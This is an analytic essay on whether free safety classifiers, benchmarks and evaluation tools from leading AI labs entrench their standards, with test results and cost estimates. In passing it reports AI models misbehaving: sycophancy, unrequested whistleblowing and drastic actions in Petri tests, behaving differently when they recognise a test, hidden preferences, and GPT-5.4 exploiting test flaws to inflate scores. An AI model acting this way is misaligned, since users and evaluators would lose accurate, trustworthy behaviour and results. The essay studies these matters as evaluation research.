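According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, though most members were researchers and engineers. The paper's lead author works at NVIDIA, and its three chairs come from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology. Other authors work for Meta, Intel, Qualcomm and universities in several countries, and one works for the European Commission's AI Office. No author is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic.

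Meta's classifier and the MLCommons categories were developed in tandem. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reported that the first trial version of the benchmark, in April 2024, used Llama Guard to grade the chatbots' answers. Meta then built Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 around the MLCommons categories. For a while, Meta's classifier helped determine which chatbots counted as safe, and Meta's own chatbots were among those a buyer might want to compare.

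MLCommons seems to have seen the problem. For the full version, it replaced the single grader with a panel of models, because a lone grader might favour systems from its own developer. It considered Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as starting points, but it keeps the panel's final line-up secret so that nobody can use the panel as a filter and get a perfect grade. The secrecy is sensible, but it also means outsiders can't tell how much the panel still reflects Meta's or Google's judgment.

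Adopting the same categories doesn't guarantee the same definitions. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists 14 categories, made up of the 12 from AILuminate, one for abusing tools that run code and a separate one for false information about elections. Meta's definition of sex-related crimes includes prostitution, which the AILuminate paper doesn't list. Meta also counts any specialised medical, legal or financial advice as a violation, while AILuminate accepts such advice if it comes with a disclaimer. A chatbot response that explains a drug's side effects and adds "ask your doctor" would meet AILuminate's standard but violate Llama Guard's.

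Under the AILuminate rule, graders look for the disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. Ghosh and colleagues say the test doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice. It also leaves out bias, environmental damage, long conversations, and expert attackers who adapt to a particular model. They say they wrote their guidelines "in alignment with US cultural norms", and they regret that nobody held a public comment period, which is common when organisations write global policies.

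Even so, the list is spreading:

- Akka's *Hazard reference*, the documentation of a software company, calls AILuminate its primary set of hazards.
- *Llama Guard*, a page in the documentation of Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, shows that the library supports Meta's classifier with all 14 categories.
- MLCommons is helping to write ISO guidance on managing AI systems.
- In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a plan, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, to turn AILuminate results into a risk label for people who buy AI.

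The risk label deserves the most attention because it would supply the Recognition premise that classifiers otherwise lack. MLCommons already invites companies to use its benchmarks when they vet suppliers. If purchasing departments do, they will choose chatbots based on a list of harms agreed on by a mostly technical working group. That list won't include bias unless a later version adds it.

However, the grading scale doesn't obviously favour the biggest labs. Every grade except the top one depends on how a chatbot compares with a reference score, set by the two best performers among fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. At least two small open models will therefore always get a Good or better, so the scale probably wasn't designed to shut out small rivals.

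These tools are free, but their terms of use vary. Meta still describes Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model. NVIDIA, which also distributes it, lists it under Meta's own Llama 4 community licence rather than a standard open-source one. OpenAI's classifier has the more permissive Apache licence, along with a usage policy. Google followed its 2024 text classifier with *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which checks images. MLCommons has published a tenth of AILuminate's practice prompts for anyone to reuse, supplies the rest on request, and keeps the official test prompts confidential.

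### How fourteen classifiers did on one test

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 free classifiers on 79,331 pieces of English text. Qwen Guard, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with only 4 billion parameters, had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe text. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75% of it, and Llama Guard 4 missed two-thirds.

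The table gives results for seven of the 14. The false positive rates follow from the recall and precision figures in the paper. The middle column covers the 11,553 hand-labelled texts.

| Classifier | Maker | Recall, all unsafe text | Recall, hand-labelled text | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | Alibaba | 84% | 95% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | NVIDIA | 77% | 88% | 31% |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 74% | 93% | 33% |
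| Granite Guardian | IBM | 69% | 86% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 45% | 65% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 33% | 63% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 25% | 36% | 7% |

Qwen Guard caught the most unsafe text partly because it flagged the most text overall, including nearly half of the safe text (last column). Harsh and colleagues counted its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have fallen to 46.75% and its rank from first to tenth. But its false positive rate would then have been about 7%, the same as OpenAI's, and its recall would still have been nearly twice OpenAI's. So Qwen Guard seems to be the better of the two classifiers on this test, whichever way the label is counted.

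A bigger worry is where the test's definition of harm came from. About 85% of the texts, including every safe one, got their labels from the Perspective API, Google's older toxicity detector. So the test, which appears to show a Chinese model beating Google's, mostly measures agreement with another Google product. Harsh and colleagues called a text unsafe if its highest toxicity score was above 0.5. About four-fifths of the "safe" texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so most of them were borderline, and a classifier would probably flag far less on an ordinary forum. The scores also averaged each prompt with the text that followed it, while the classifiers judged only the prompts, so some may have been marked wrong because of text they weren't given.

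The choice of harms counted against Llama Guard in particular. Its recall was 81% for violence and 82% for suicide and self-harm, but 19% for harassment and 12% for profanity. Harsh and colleagues suspect that it matches keywords without understanding the text. A simpler explanation is that neither harassment nor profanity is on its list of categories. The test, meanwhile, left out weapons, cybercrime, privacy and copyright, all of which are. Meta's own test found the same false positive rate in English, 11%, but a recall of 69%, about double. (Meta was checking chatbot answers, not prompts, so the two tests aren't quite alike.)

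Differences in how harm is defined don't explain all the missed content. Google trained ShieldGemma on harassment and profanity, yet it caught only about one in six examples of harassment and one in seven of profanity. OpenAI's model had the worst recall of the seven even on the hand-labelled texts. It needs a policy to work from, so Harsh and colleagues had to supply one for each category, and its low score partly reflects how well those policies suited it. A small firm writing its first policy will probably do no better than these three researchers did.

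Google's paper had ranked the models differently. In that paper, the smallest ShieldGemma, the size that Harsh and colleagues used, beat WildGuard on Google's own test and on OpenAI's data, and roughly tied with it on ToxicChat. In Harsh and colleagues' results, WildGuard won easily. Thresholds explain some of the reversal, because Google reported ShieldGemma's results at whichever threshold gave the best score, while Harsh and colleagues used its plain Yes or No answer. It would have counted heavily against Embedding if independent tests had ranked the models in the same order as Google did, but they ranked them differently.

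A classifier's popularity is poor evidence that it will catch what a small firm cares about. A forum with 100 harassing posts a day might install Llama Guard because everyone seems to support it. At the recall in this test, Llama Guard would catch about 19 of them. Qwen Guard would catch about 78, but would also raise more false alarms. The forum may never find out, because nobody counts the posts that a classifier misses. It would learn more by labelling a few hundred of its own posts and running three or four classifiers on them, which takes perhaps a day or two.

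The results also count against the idea that one group of incumbents already defines harm for everybody. Alibaba had the best recall, followed by NVIDIA, a nonprofit institute and IBM. The classifiers use different lists of harms, ranging from the four categories ShieldGemma advertises to Nemotron's 23. A firm that dislikes Google's or Meta's definition can choose another right away. The nearest thing to a common definition is the MLCommons list, which Google and Meta influence but don't control. Classifiers would entrench a standard only if buyers insisted on one particular list, and so far there is evidence that this is planned but not that it is happening.

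### Other languages and other ideas of harm

The choice is narrower for anyone who doesn't work in English. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4's recall falls from 69% in English to an average of 43% across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The false positive rate also falls, from 11% to 3%, so the classifier flags less in those languages. Compared with Llama Guard 3, recall rose by four points in English and dropped by two in the others. A company that cites Llama Guard as its safeguard is offering Thai speakers weaker protection than English speakers.

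Google limited the data it generated for ShieldGemma to English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used a general-knowledge exam, which it says doesn't directly measure classification. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model averaged 81% on the exam but scored 60% in Yoruba, which gives some reason to doubt that it would apply a Yoruba policy as well as a French one. None of these figures separates dialects, so an average for Hindi or English can hide poor results for people who speak the language differently from whoever wrote the training examples. A developer with such users would have to test for that itself.

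AILuminate began in American English. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that version 1.1 added French, and MLCommons (2025) announced a trial in Chinese and a partnership with NASSCOM to develop a Hindi version. MLCommons had already found that translation wasn't enough. Its main suppliers had produced Hindi prompts using machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. It therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, to write new prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists and wrote 1,000 prompts for each category. Masakhane, a group that works on African languages, is studying which of those languages are ready for a similar effort. One known obstacle is that the models that would do the grading don't cover many of them well enough.

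People also disagree about which harms belong on the list. *Libra* (2025) presents a safeguard for Chinese-language AI. Its rules overlap with Meta's on crime, privacy and self-harm, but one also requires chatbots to stay out of moral debates and make no value judgments. A chatbot that argued for legalising euthanasia would break that rule, but AILuminate has no category for taking sides in a moral argument.

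## Evaluation tools and who decides how a model is tested

Unlike a classifier, which judges messages that other people wrote, an evaluation first has to create the situation it tests. Petri's code and documentation are public, so the decisions behind each test are fairly easy to find.

### How Petri tests a model

Each Petri test begins with a seed, a few sentences of plain English that describe a scenario. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one seed from start to finish. The seed instructs a language model, called the auditor, to play someone at the start of a manic episode and see whether the model being tested, called the target, goes along with that person's destructive plans. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, then a first message from a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night.

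The target replies, the auditor writes the next message, and the two continue for up to 30 turns. If the scenario needs tools, such as an email account, the auditor invents them and makes up their results, so no real email is sent. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different message. For example, if the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, drop the part about the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor's context but not the target's, so the auditor can check whether the target still responds cautiously to a milder request.

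A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension on a list, giving a written reason that cites particular messages. In the Nevada example, the target gets 6 for sycophancy because it helped once the request sounded milder. The judge also rates the test itself, for instance on how realistic the scenario looked, and Meridian Labs advises checking those ratings before trusting the others.

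Anthropic ran the first study in October 2025, on 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and so best, overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-4o, two Gemini models and the Chinese model Kimi K2 did worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. Anthropic called the exercise "very provisional" and admitted that comparisons were harder because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

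The results weren't uniformly favourable to Anthropic, although a company coming first on its own test is a natural reason for suspicion. Claude Opus 3 was one of the two most sycophantic models. In a separate experiment on seven models, Claude Opus 4.1 was the most likely to report its fictional employer's wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which added 70 seeds and newer models, ranked Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 roughly level at the top. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic, unrequested actions.

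Anthropic rebuilt the software for Petri 3.0 so that users can change the auditor and the target separately. It also connected Petri to Bloom, another of its free tools, which also writes the scenarios. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the user describes a behaviour, such as encouraging someone's fantastical beliefs, and a language model turns the description into seeds and a scoring guide. Petri's auditor and judge then run the tests as usual. Petri is better for exploring many behaviours, and Bloom for measuring one repeatedly.

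Bloom lets the user choose what to test, but a model now makes many of the smaller choices, and these can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Petri, Bloom, and sycophantic guilt* warns that people who use the tools naively may measure a particular kind of sycophancy instead of what they meant to measure.

### Choices in the seeds and the scores

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, all of which users can replace. Anthropic says a model's absolute score depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour being measured, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". It therefore recommends comparing models with each other.

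That helps less than it might, because the mix of seeds can also change the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 0.8 on seeds about flattery and 0.1 on seeds about seeking power, while model B scores 0.2 and 0.5. In a set of 80 flattery seeds and 20 power seeds, A averages 0.66 and B averages 0.26, so B looks much safer. If the proportions are reversed, A averages 0.24 and B 0.44, so A looks safer even though neither model has changed. The tiny gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in the first study therefore deserves very little weight, though only a fairly strange set of seeds would bring a model from 0.44 to the top.

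Anthropic advises people writing seeds to try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This could easily work against Anthropic, since the seeds that are kept may be ones that make a Claude model misbehave. Or the seeds could test for weaknesses that Anthropic has already found and fixed, and miss failings specific to other labs' models. Seeds written by xAI or Alibaba would help to show which is the case.

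Omissions from the seeds can matter more than how the seeds are weighted. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which studied models with hidden preferences, explains that Petri under-reports these preferences in its default form. None of its seeds instructs the auditor to look for an odd preference, and the judge has no dimension for scoring one. The researchers replaced the seeds with five of their own, replaced the scoring, and kept the rest of the software. The default version therefore reflects Anthropic's idea of what to look for, but a competent team can remove it.

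The scoring dimensions also involve moral judgments. Anthropic thinks today's models generally shouldn't report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, because they often have partial information and misunderstand it. There is good evidence for this, including some models' attempts to report a fictional company for putting sugar in candy. But a firm that sells fraud-detection software might want a model that reports suspected wrongdoing more often, and a test that treated every such report as a fault would count against its product.

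Some choices that look purely technical change the conditions under which models are tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic turned off extended reasoning by default in its own and OpenAI's models, hoping to see more varied behaviour. Customers who leave reasoning on are therefore using the models under different conditions from those in the charts.

Whoever runs a test also chooses which models act as auditor and judge. Meridian Labs' sample commands for new users have Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the target. Anyone can substitute other models by changing a few words, but many people will copy the example. This matters if different judges give different scores.

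### Whether judges favour models from their own maker

Most recent evidence suggests that safety tools given away by leading labs do somewhat entrench standards that favour those labs. The effect is hard to measure, because a model used as a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by keeping the model being judged the same and changing the judge. Four families of open-weight models compared pairs of answers, 9,312 times in total. Alibaba's Qwen got 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

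The simpler method of checking whether a judge prefers its own family to the others would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased and another family, Yi, looked almost fair, mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. Familiarity may explain part of the real effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the favouritism by 61%.

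*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper from Amazon, compared judges' scores with a checkable outcome, whether a customer-service agent had completed the customer's task. Judges favoured their own family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as their actual success rates, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). But when two agents were nearly equal, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% when they were far apart. The best Claude and the best GPT are usually nearly equal on Petri.

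Judge models differ in how strongly they favour their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tested how models handle complaints, all four judges were most generous to models from their own family, though GPT-5 showed the weakest bias. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' requests, found almost no favouritism in Grok 4.5. But GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from its own family, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sol recognised the output of a related model or applied different standards.

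None of these were safety tests. Checking a transcript for lies may leave a judge model less room for subjective preference than choosing the better answer. Petri 2.0's results could show whether its judges favour their own companies' models, since judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript. Each target model was tested on 181 seeds with each of two auditors, giving 362 transcripts and, with three judges, 1,086 scores. Awuni and colleagues' method would apply directly. If Claude scores Claude models more favourably than Gemini and GPT do on the same transcripts, and the gap is smaller for other companies' models, then Claude is biased towards Claude models.

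A mixed panel is a sensible precaution, but it protects the companies represented on it more than others. Suppose each judge scores its own family's models 6 points too high out of 100 (an invented figure). Averaging the three judges' scores gives Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 2 extra points each, so none gains an advantage over the other two, but a start-up with no judge on the panel gets no extra points. That 2-point gap makes no practical difference to a model that is 30 points behind, but it might to a small developer whose model is as safe as the leaders'.

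The auditor could be biased as well. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place* suggests that an auditor might ask models from its own family easier questions, or be harsher on another company's models. This is only an argument so far. Using two auditors from different companies, as Petri 2.0 did, partly guards against this bias.

Outsiders can also correct the judge. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* compared human ratings of whether a model had noticed the test with the judge's scores, then changed Petri's judge to score one dimension at a time. It used the average of the two judges that agreed best with the human ratings, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. That is roughly how an open tool should work, though someone has to collect the human ratings.

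### Why the software around a model changes its score

Petri mostly measures how a model tends to behave. Other evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice computer network. Their results depend heavily on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. A model that could finish a long task may fail because the harness doesn't save its progress or let it try again after an error.

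OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session and kept the details that mattered. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that performance on the institute's own exercise improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), and was still improving at the highest budget. A tester who stops paying for tokens too soon may therefore wrongly conclude that a model "can't" do something dangerous. This is a particular problem for testers without much money.

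Scores can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model is likely to fail at it. It first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

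OpenAI's main recommendation is to match the harness to the claim, which is good advice regardless of who gives it. An evaluator should use the strongest realistic setup to find out the most a model could do. When comparing two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance.

The more contentious part concerns Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI asks people who test the capabilities of its models to use Codex as a "common floor", which means that at least one run should go through it. The technical case is strong. Codex is what many users have, so testing a model without it could miss abilities that the public can already use. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a better harness also makes the model look more dangerous. It is difficult to see that as a company rigging the test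 in its favour. (A high capability score is good advertising too, so OpenAI's incentives are perhaps not quite as pure as that.)

The playbook goes further when it suggests that "an open-source harness such as Codex CLI" could serve as the shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. OpenAI's models have presumably been trained far more with Codex than a start-up's have. On a test of useful coding, the start-up's model might therefore look worse than it is and lose sales. On a test of hacking ability, the same handicap would make the model look safer than it is, which would help the start-up but be bad for the public. Only the first of these distortions would entrench OpenAI.

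It is unclear how large the distortion would be. The playbook mentions that using Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness changed both scores and costs on CORE-Bench, another public test, so a lab's harness can affect the results. One way to check the size of the effect would be to run models from several developers through Codex CLI, Claude Code and a harness that belongs to neither company. If the models ranked in the same order each time, the choice of harness wouldn't matter much. METR already uses a small set of reusable harnesses for all the models it reports on together, which seems a better basis for a standard than any one company's product.

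Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model inside the software that customers use, with its real instructions and tools. PyPI's *Dish* page names Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Dish makes tests of these products more realistic, but a small developer with its own coding agent doesn't get the same benefit until somebody connects that agent to Dish.

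OpenAI says its recommendations are meant to inform national and international standards, and it has since tied the playbook to its testing work with US and UK government institutes. But it mostly wants standards to require disclosures. An evaluator would report which claim it was testing, which system and harness it used, how much it spent and how it looked for cheating. Codex isn't required, and a rival could meet every item with its own software. The risk is instead that an official who needs an example of an acceptable harness will take the one in the playbook, and examples in official guidance tend to become what everyone uses.

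### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI published a second document, by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document's four areas for assessment and seven principles for how the work should run. The first area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity such as training or releasing a model. OpenAI wants several assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether its training methods reward deception.

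The second area is safeguards. Assessors with partial inside knowledge of the system would try to get past its protections, including those meant to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI has invited people to investigate serious questions, even though it may not like the answers.

The terms also give labs time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and let labs request redactions. Time for fixes is reasonable, because publishing an attack that still works helps people who want to use it. Redactions are harder to judge from outside, because readers can't tell whether the missing text contained a trade secret or something embarrassing to the lab.

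Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes a November agreement with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, controls the rest of its report and will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

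OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other participants, Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

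The effect on rivals depends on whether these terms spread. If customers come to expect assessors on site, a ten-person company will struggle to host them. If they come to expect a redacted report, every lab, including the incumbents, will face an easier standard, and the public will lose out. However, Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers will be able to compare what OpenAI allowed with a standard that OpenAI didn't write.

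### Inspect and the case for public software

Inspect, the UK institute's free program, is the best counterexample to the idea that leading labs supply the tools everyone else has to use. Evaluators use it to run tests, store the transcripts and read them. Anthropic, an incumbent, adopted this government standard for its own tools. Petri has run on Inspect from the start, as The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* noted, and Bloom runs on it too.

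METR also switched to Inspect, from a framework called Vivaria, while expanding its set of tasks. It then retested models under the new setup so that old and new scores would be comparable. This suggests that even an evaluator whose results depend on a long series of comparable measurements can leave a tool, but has to redo a lot of work. However, METR, like Apollo Research, was moving to the popular tool rather than away from it.

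Inspect is a limited example because it determines only how a test runs. Its users still decide what to ask and how to mark the answers. If an evaluator uses this government-written software to run Anthropic's seeds with Claude as the judge, the results will reflect Anthropic's choices just as much as before.

The institute, for example, had the skill to build Inspect, yet it used an early version of Petri to build some of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nothing suggests that this made the tests lenient, and the institute wrote its own evaluations with the tool. Still, good scenarios are evidently expensive enough that even a government will borrow them. Since the software to run them already exists, public money might do more for independence by paying for seeds and human ratings.

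### What benchmark developers know about the use of their tests

Most people who publish a safety test would welcome the wide adoption that critics worry about. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method) for *Between Rigor and Reality*, a Carnegie Mellon University study. The developers hoped that people would use their work to compare models and hold companies to account, but often didn't know whether anyone used it. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had used it.

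The industry interviewees didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on internal evaluations that drew on attempts to break the model, records of real use and user complaints. Li and colleagues say that companies rarely share these evaluations or let outsiders examine them. One interviewee thought companies often published safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign".

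The researchers interviewed only five people, whom they found mainly through their own contacts and social media. The interviewees had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so their experience may not apply to tests for hacking or sabotage. But the study does count against the simplest form of the Adoption premise, because releasing a test for free usually doesn't make it a standard, or even popular.

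An incumbent's advantage may lie in the usage data and tests it keeps private. A company with millions of users can see how its model fails in ordinary conversations and write new tests for those failures. A start-up that downloads a public benchmark gets neither the data nor the new tests. Petri is a partial exception because Anthropic uses it on its own models, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight the company gives it relative to its private tests.

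Upkeep may determine which tools spread. Four of the five interviewees had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to, because it cost too much or nobody seemed to be using them. The fifth gave each of his datasets an expiry date because he thought published questions soon end up in models' training data. Petri, by contrast, went through three versions between October 2025 and May 2026. Evaluators will usually choose a maintained tool from a leading lab over an abandoned one from a university, and they will be right to, whatever they think of the lab.

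## Whether free tools lower costs for smaller developers

A small developer that wants to show its product is safe must pay to build a tool, adapt it to the product, run it, and employ people to act on the results. A donated tool removes nearly all of the building cost, and most of the upkeep too if the donor or a steward keeps it current. It can make adapting cheaper, but does little to reduce running costs or wages. Free tools therefore probably do help small platforms, which mainly struggle to build anything at all. For start-ups that train their own models, whether free tools lower costs depends more on how much testing regulators and customers come to expect.

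### What a donation removes

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a company could train its own classifier, but Fortune (2025) described this as time-consuming and potentially expensive because developers first had to collect examples. With the free model, they only have to supply a written policy.

Fortune also reported a suspicion that OpenAI was giving away safety tools because they might reduce Anthropic's advantage with business customers, whom Anthropic had been winning partly because they thought its models had stronger guardrails. If that was the reason, small developers gained from competition between two incumbents. Reducing a rival's advantage would also be the kind of return that, by Stigler's reasoning, an incumbent would want before helping newcomers.

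Someone still has to write the policy that a tool like gpt-oss-safeguard applies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. It offers ready-made policies on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay, which developers can paste into gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model. OpenAI calls them a starting point and urges developers to adapt them, but many small teams will use them unchanged because they want to avoid that work. Those teams will then adopt OpenAI's view of what suits a teenager, which was formed with advice from outside groups such as Common Sense Media. This brings back some of the built-in lab standards that user-written policies were supposed to remove.

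Adapting a tool also takes engineers. The Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a child safety hackathon where companies sent senior engineers to help others test and integrate their own contributed tools, and OpenAI helped people try gpt-oss-safeguard. This suggests that putting a model to use is harder than downloading it. In *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, Khan (2025) worries that smaller developers and nonprofits may lack the resources or expertise to adapt free tools, and suggests training, grants and technical support.

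Wages are the hardest cost to remove. O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025), in *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs*, contrast software, which is a fixed cost, with human review, which costs more as a platform grows. Their main example is Facebook in Germany, where Nazi content is illegal and platforms that host it face large fines. Facebook had over 1,000 moderators for about 43 million German users, out of 15,000 worldwide in 2020. O'Grady and Scott Morton calculate that Germany had about seven times as many moderators per user as the rest of the world. This is probably too high, because they put Germany at under 1% of Facebook's users. Facebook had about 2.8 billion monthly users at the end of 2020, so Germany's share was about 1.5% and the ratio was between four and five. Even at the lower ratio, Facebook relied on many people as well as software when the law required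 better moderation.

In 2025, O'Grady and Scott Morton saw no way to meet safety standards without paying those people, though they accepted that better AI might change this. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the human share of the work is probably shrinking. O'Grady and Scott Morton also warn that dominant platforms may steer regulators towards automated solutions because these are cheaper, even if they don't make users safe enough. A free automated tool would help this strategy, since a regulator could say that everyone can afford it. Any resulting loss of safety would harm the public more than small firms.

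Donated classifiers mostly help small platforms, because they remove the fixed cost of building one, which weighs most heavily on small firms. Building a classifier costs the same whether it will screen a thousand posts a day or a billion. Moderators' wages and the computing bill for running a classifier, by contrast, grow roughly in line with the number of posts. A forum with a thousandth of Facebook's traffic therefore pays about a thousandth as much for these, or a bit more because it needs at least one moderator for each language.

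Developers pay most of the cost of an evaluation once per model, however few customers the model has. A donated evaluation saves a start-up the cost of building the tests, but running them may cost the start-up as much as it costs Google.

### What small platforms say they save

Safety engineers have complained for years about rebuilding the same tools. Juliet Shen, who worked at Snap, Grindr and Google before joining ROOST, told Platformer that most of the engineers and product managers interviewed for the project were frustrated at having to do this at every company. Companies that bought a tool instead risked losing access to it. The chat service Discord was a customer of the safety company Smyte until Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its clients half an hour after announcing the deal. Discord then had to build its own system, although Snap, Reddit and others had already built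 much the same thing. A platform that already holds a copy of a tool under a permissive licence can keep using it even if another company buys the developer.

In Techdirt's *To Foster Competition In Social Media, Invest In Open Source Trust And Safety Tools*, Betsy Masiello and Derek Slater, who run a technology policy firm, argue that new online safety laws raise the cost of entering the market. Anyone who wants more rivals to the big platforms, they say, should therefore want cheap safety tools as well. The professionals they interviewed were uneasy about relying on a few vendors, because larger companies tend to buy the start-ups. At the time, Discord wanted to release its in-house rules engine but hoped someone else would maintain it. ROOST has since become the steward of Osprey, a rules engine that Discord donated.

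The most detailed figures on savings come from Bluesky, a social network that adopted Osprey. Its analysts used to need an engineer to change the code to add a rule, for instance to catch accounts selling spam T-shirts. With Osprey they can write the rules themselves, and they now write 22 a month, up from 13. According to ROOST, early estimates put the saving on data storage at about 70%, or a little over $70,000 a year.

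This evidence is useful but limited. ROOST maintains the tool and wrote the case study. The $70,000 covers only storage, and the case study gives no figure for the engineers' time, which may well be worth more. Bluesky also had about 39 million users in September 2025, so it is small only compared with platforms like Facebook. ROOST's conference slides list two other users, Discord itself and Matrix.org, which was adopting Osprey for its decentralised network.

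Coop, ROOST's free software for reviewing reported posts, gives a better idea of what a tiny team would pay. Shen said in *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, a June 2026 Off Protocol interview, that one service with millions of messages runs it for less than $200 a month. Her interviewer, Alex Garnett of Bluesky, had just installed the new version, which needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, down from 20. He thought hosting could cost as little as $10 a month. He also said that a two-person team building a new app doesn't start with moderation. Many such teams depend on Bluesky's moderators for ordinary posts and have no way to moderate the new kinds of content they add.

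Even Coop still lacked a complete guide to getting posts into the system, the sort of gap that takes a small team a week to work around. The $200 also doesn't include the cost of having people read the posts.

Discord donated Osprey, and ROOST bought Coop from a start-up called Cove, so neither tool came from a leading AI lab. Google and OpenAI were among the funders who gave ROOST its first $27 million, so they helped to fund these savings without designing the software. That seems rather good for small platforms, which get the help without a lab's idea of what counts as harm.

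There is much less evidence for the labs' own tools, and there seems to be no published measurement of what any small developer has saved by using a safety tool from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was downloaded 5,595 times in one month from OpenAI's model page, but it is unclear how many of those downloads came from small firms. Running it also requires an H100, an expensive data-centre chip, or a rented equivalent. Petri's best-known outside user is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Khan wrote in March 2025 that ROOST could win over reluctant platforms by demonstrating lower operating costs, and ROOST still listed wide adoption as a goal for 2026.

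### How a donation could raise the bill

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule requires 5,000 test runs on every new model, and each run uses 10 million tokens at $5 per million. Each run costs $50, so the full set costs $250,000. Building the test software costs $400,000, while adapting a donated version costs $40,000. The donation cuts the total from $650,000 to $290,000, which matters a lot to a firm with $10 million in revenue.

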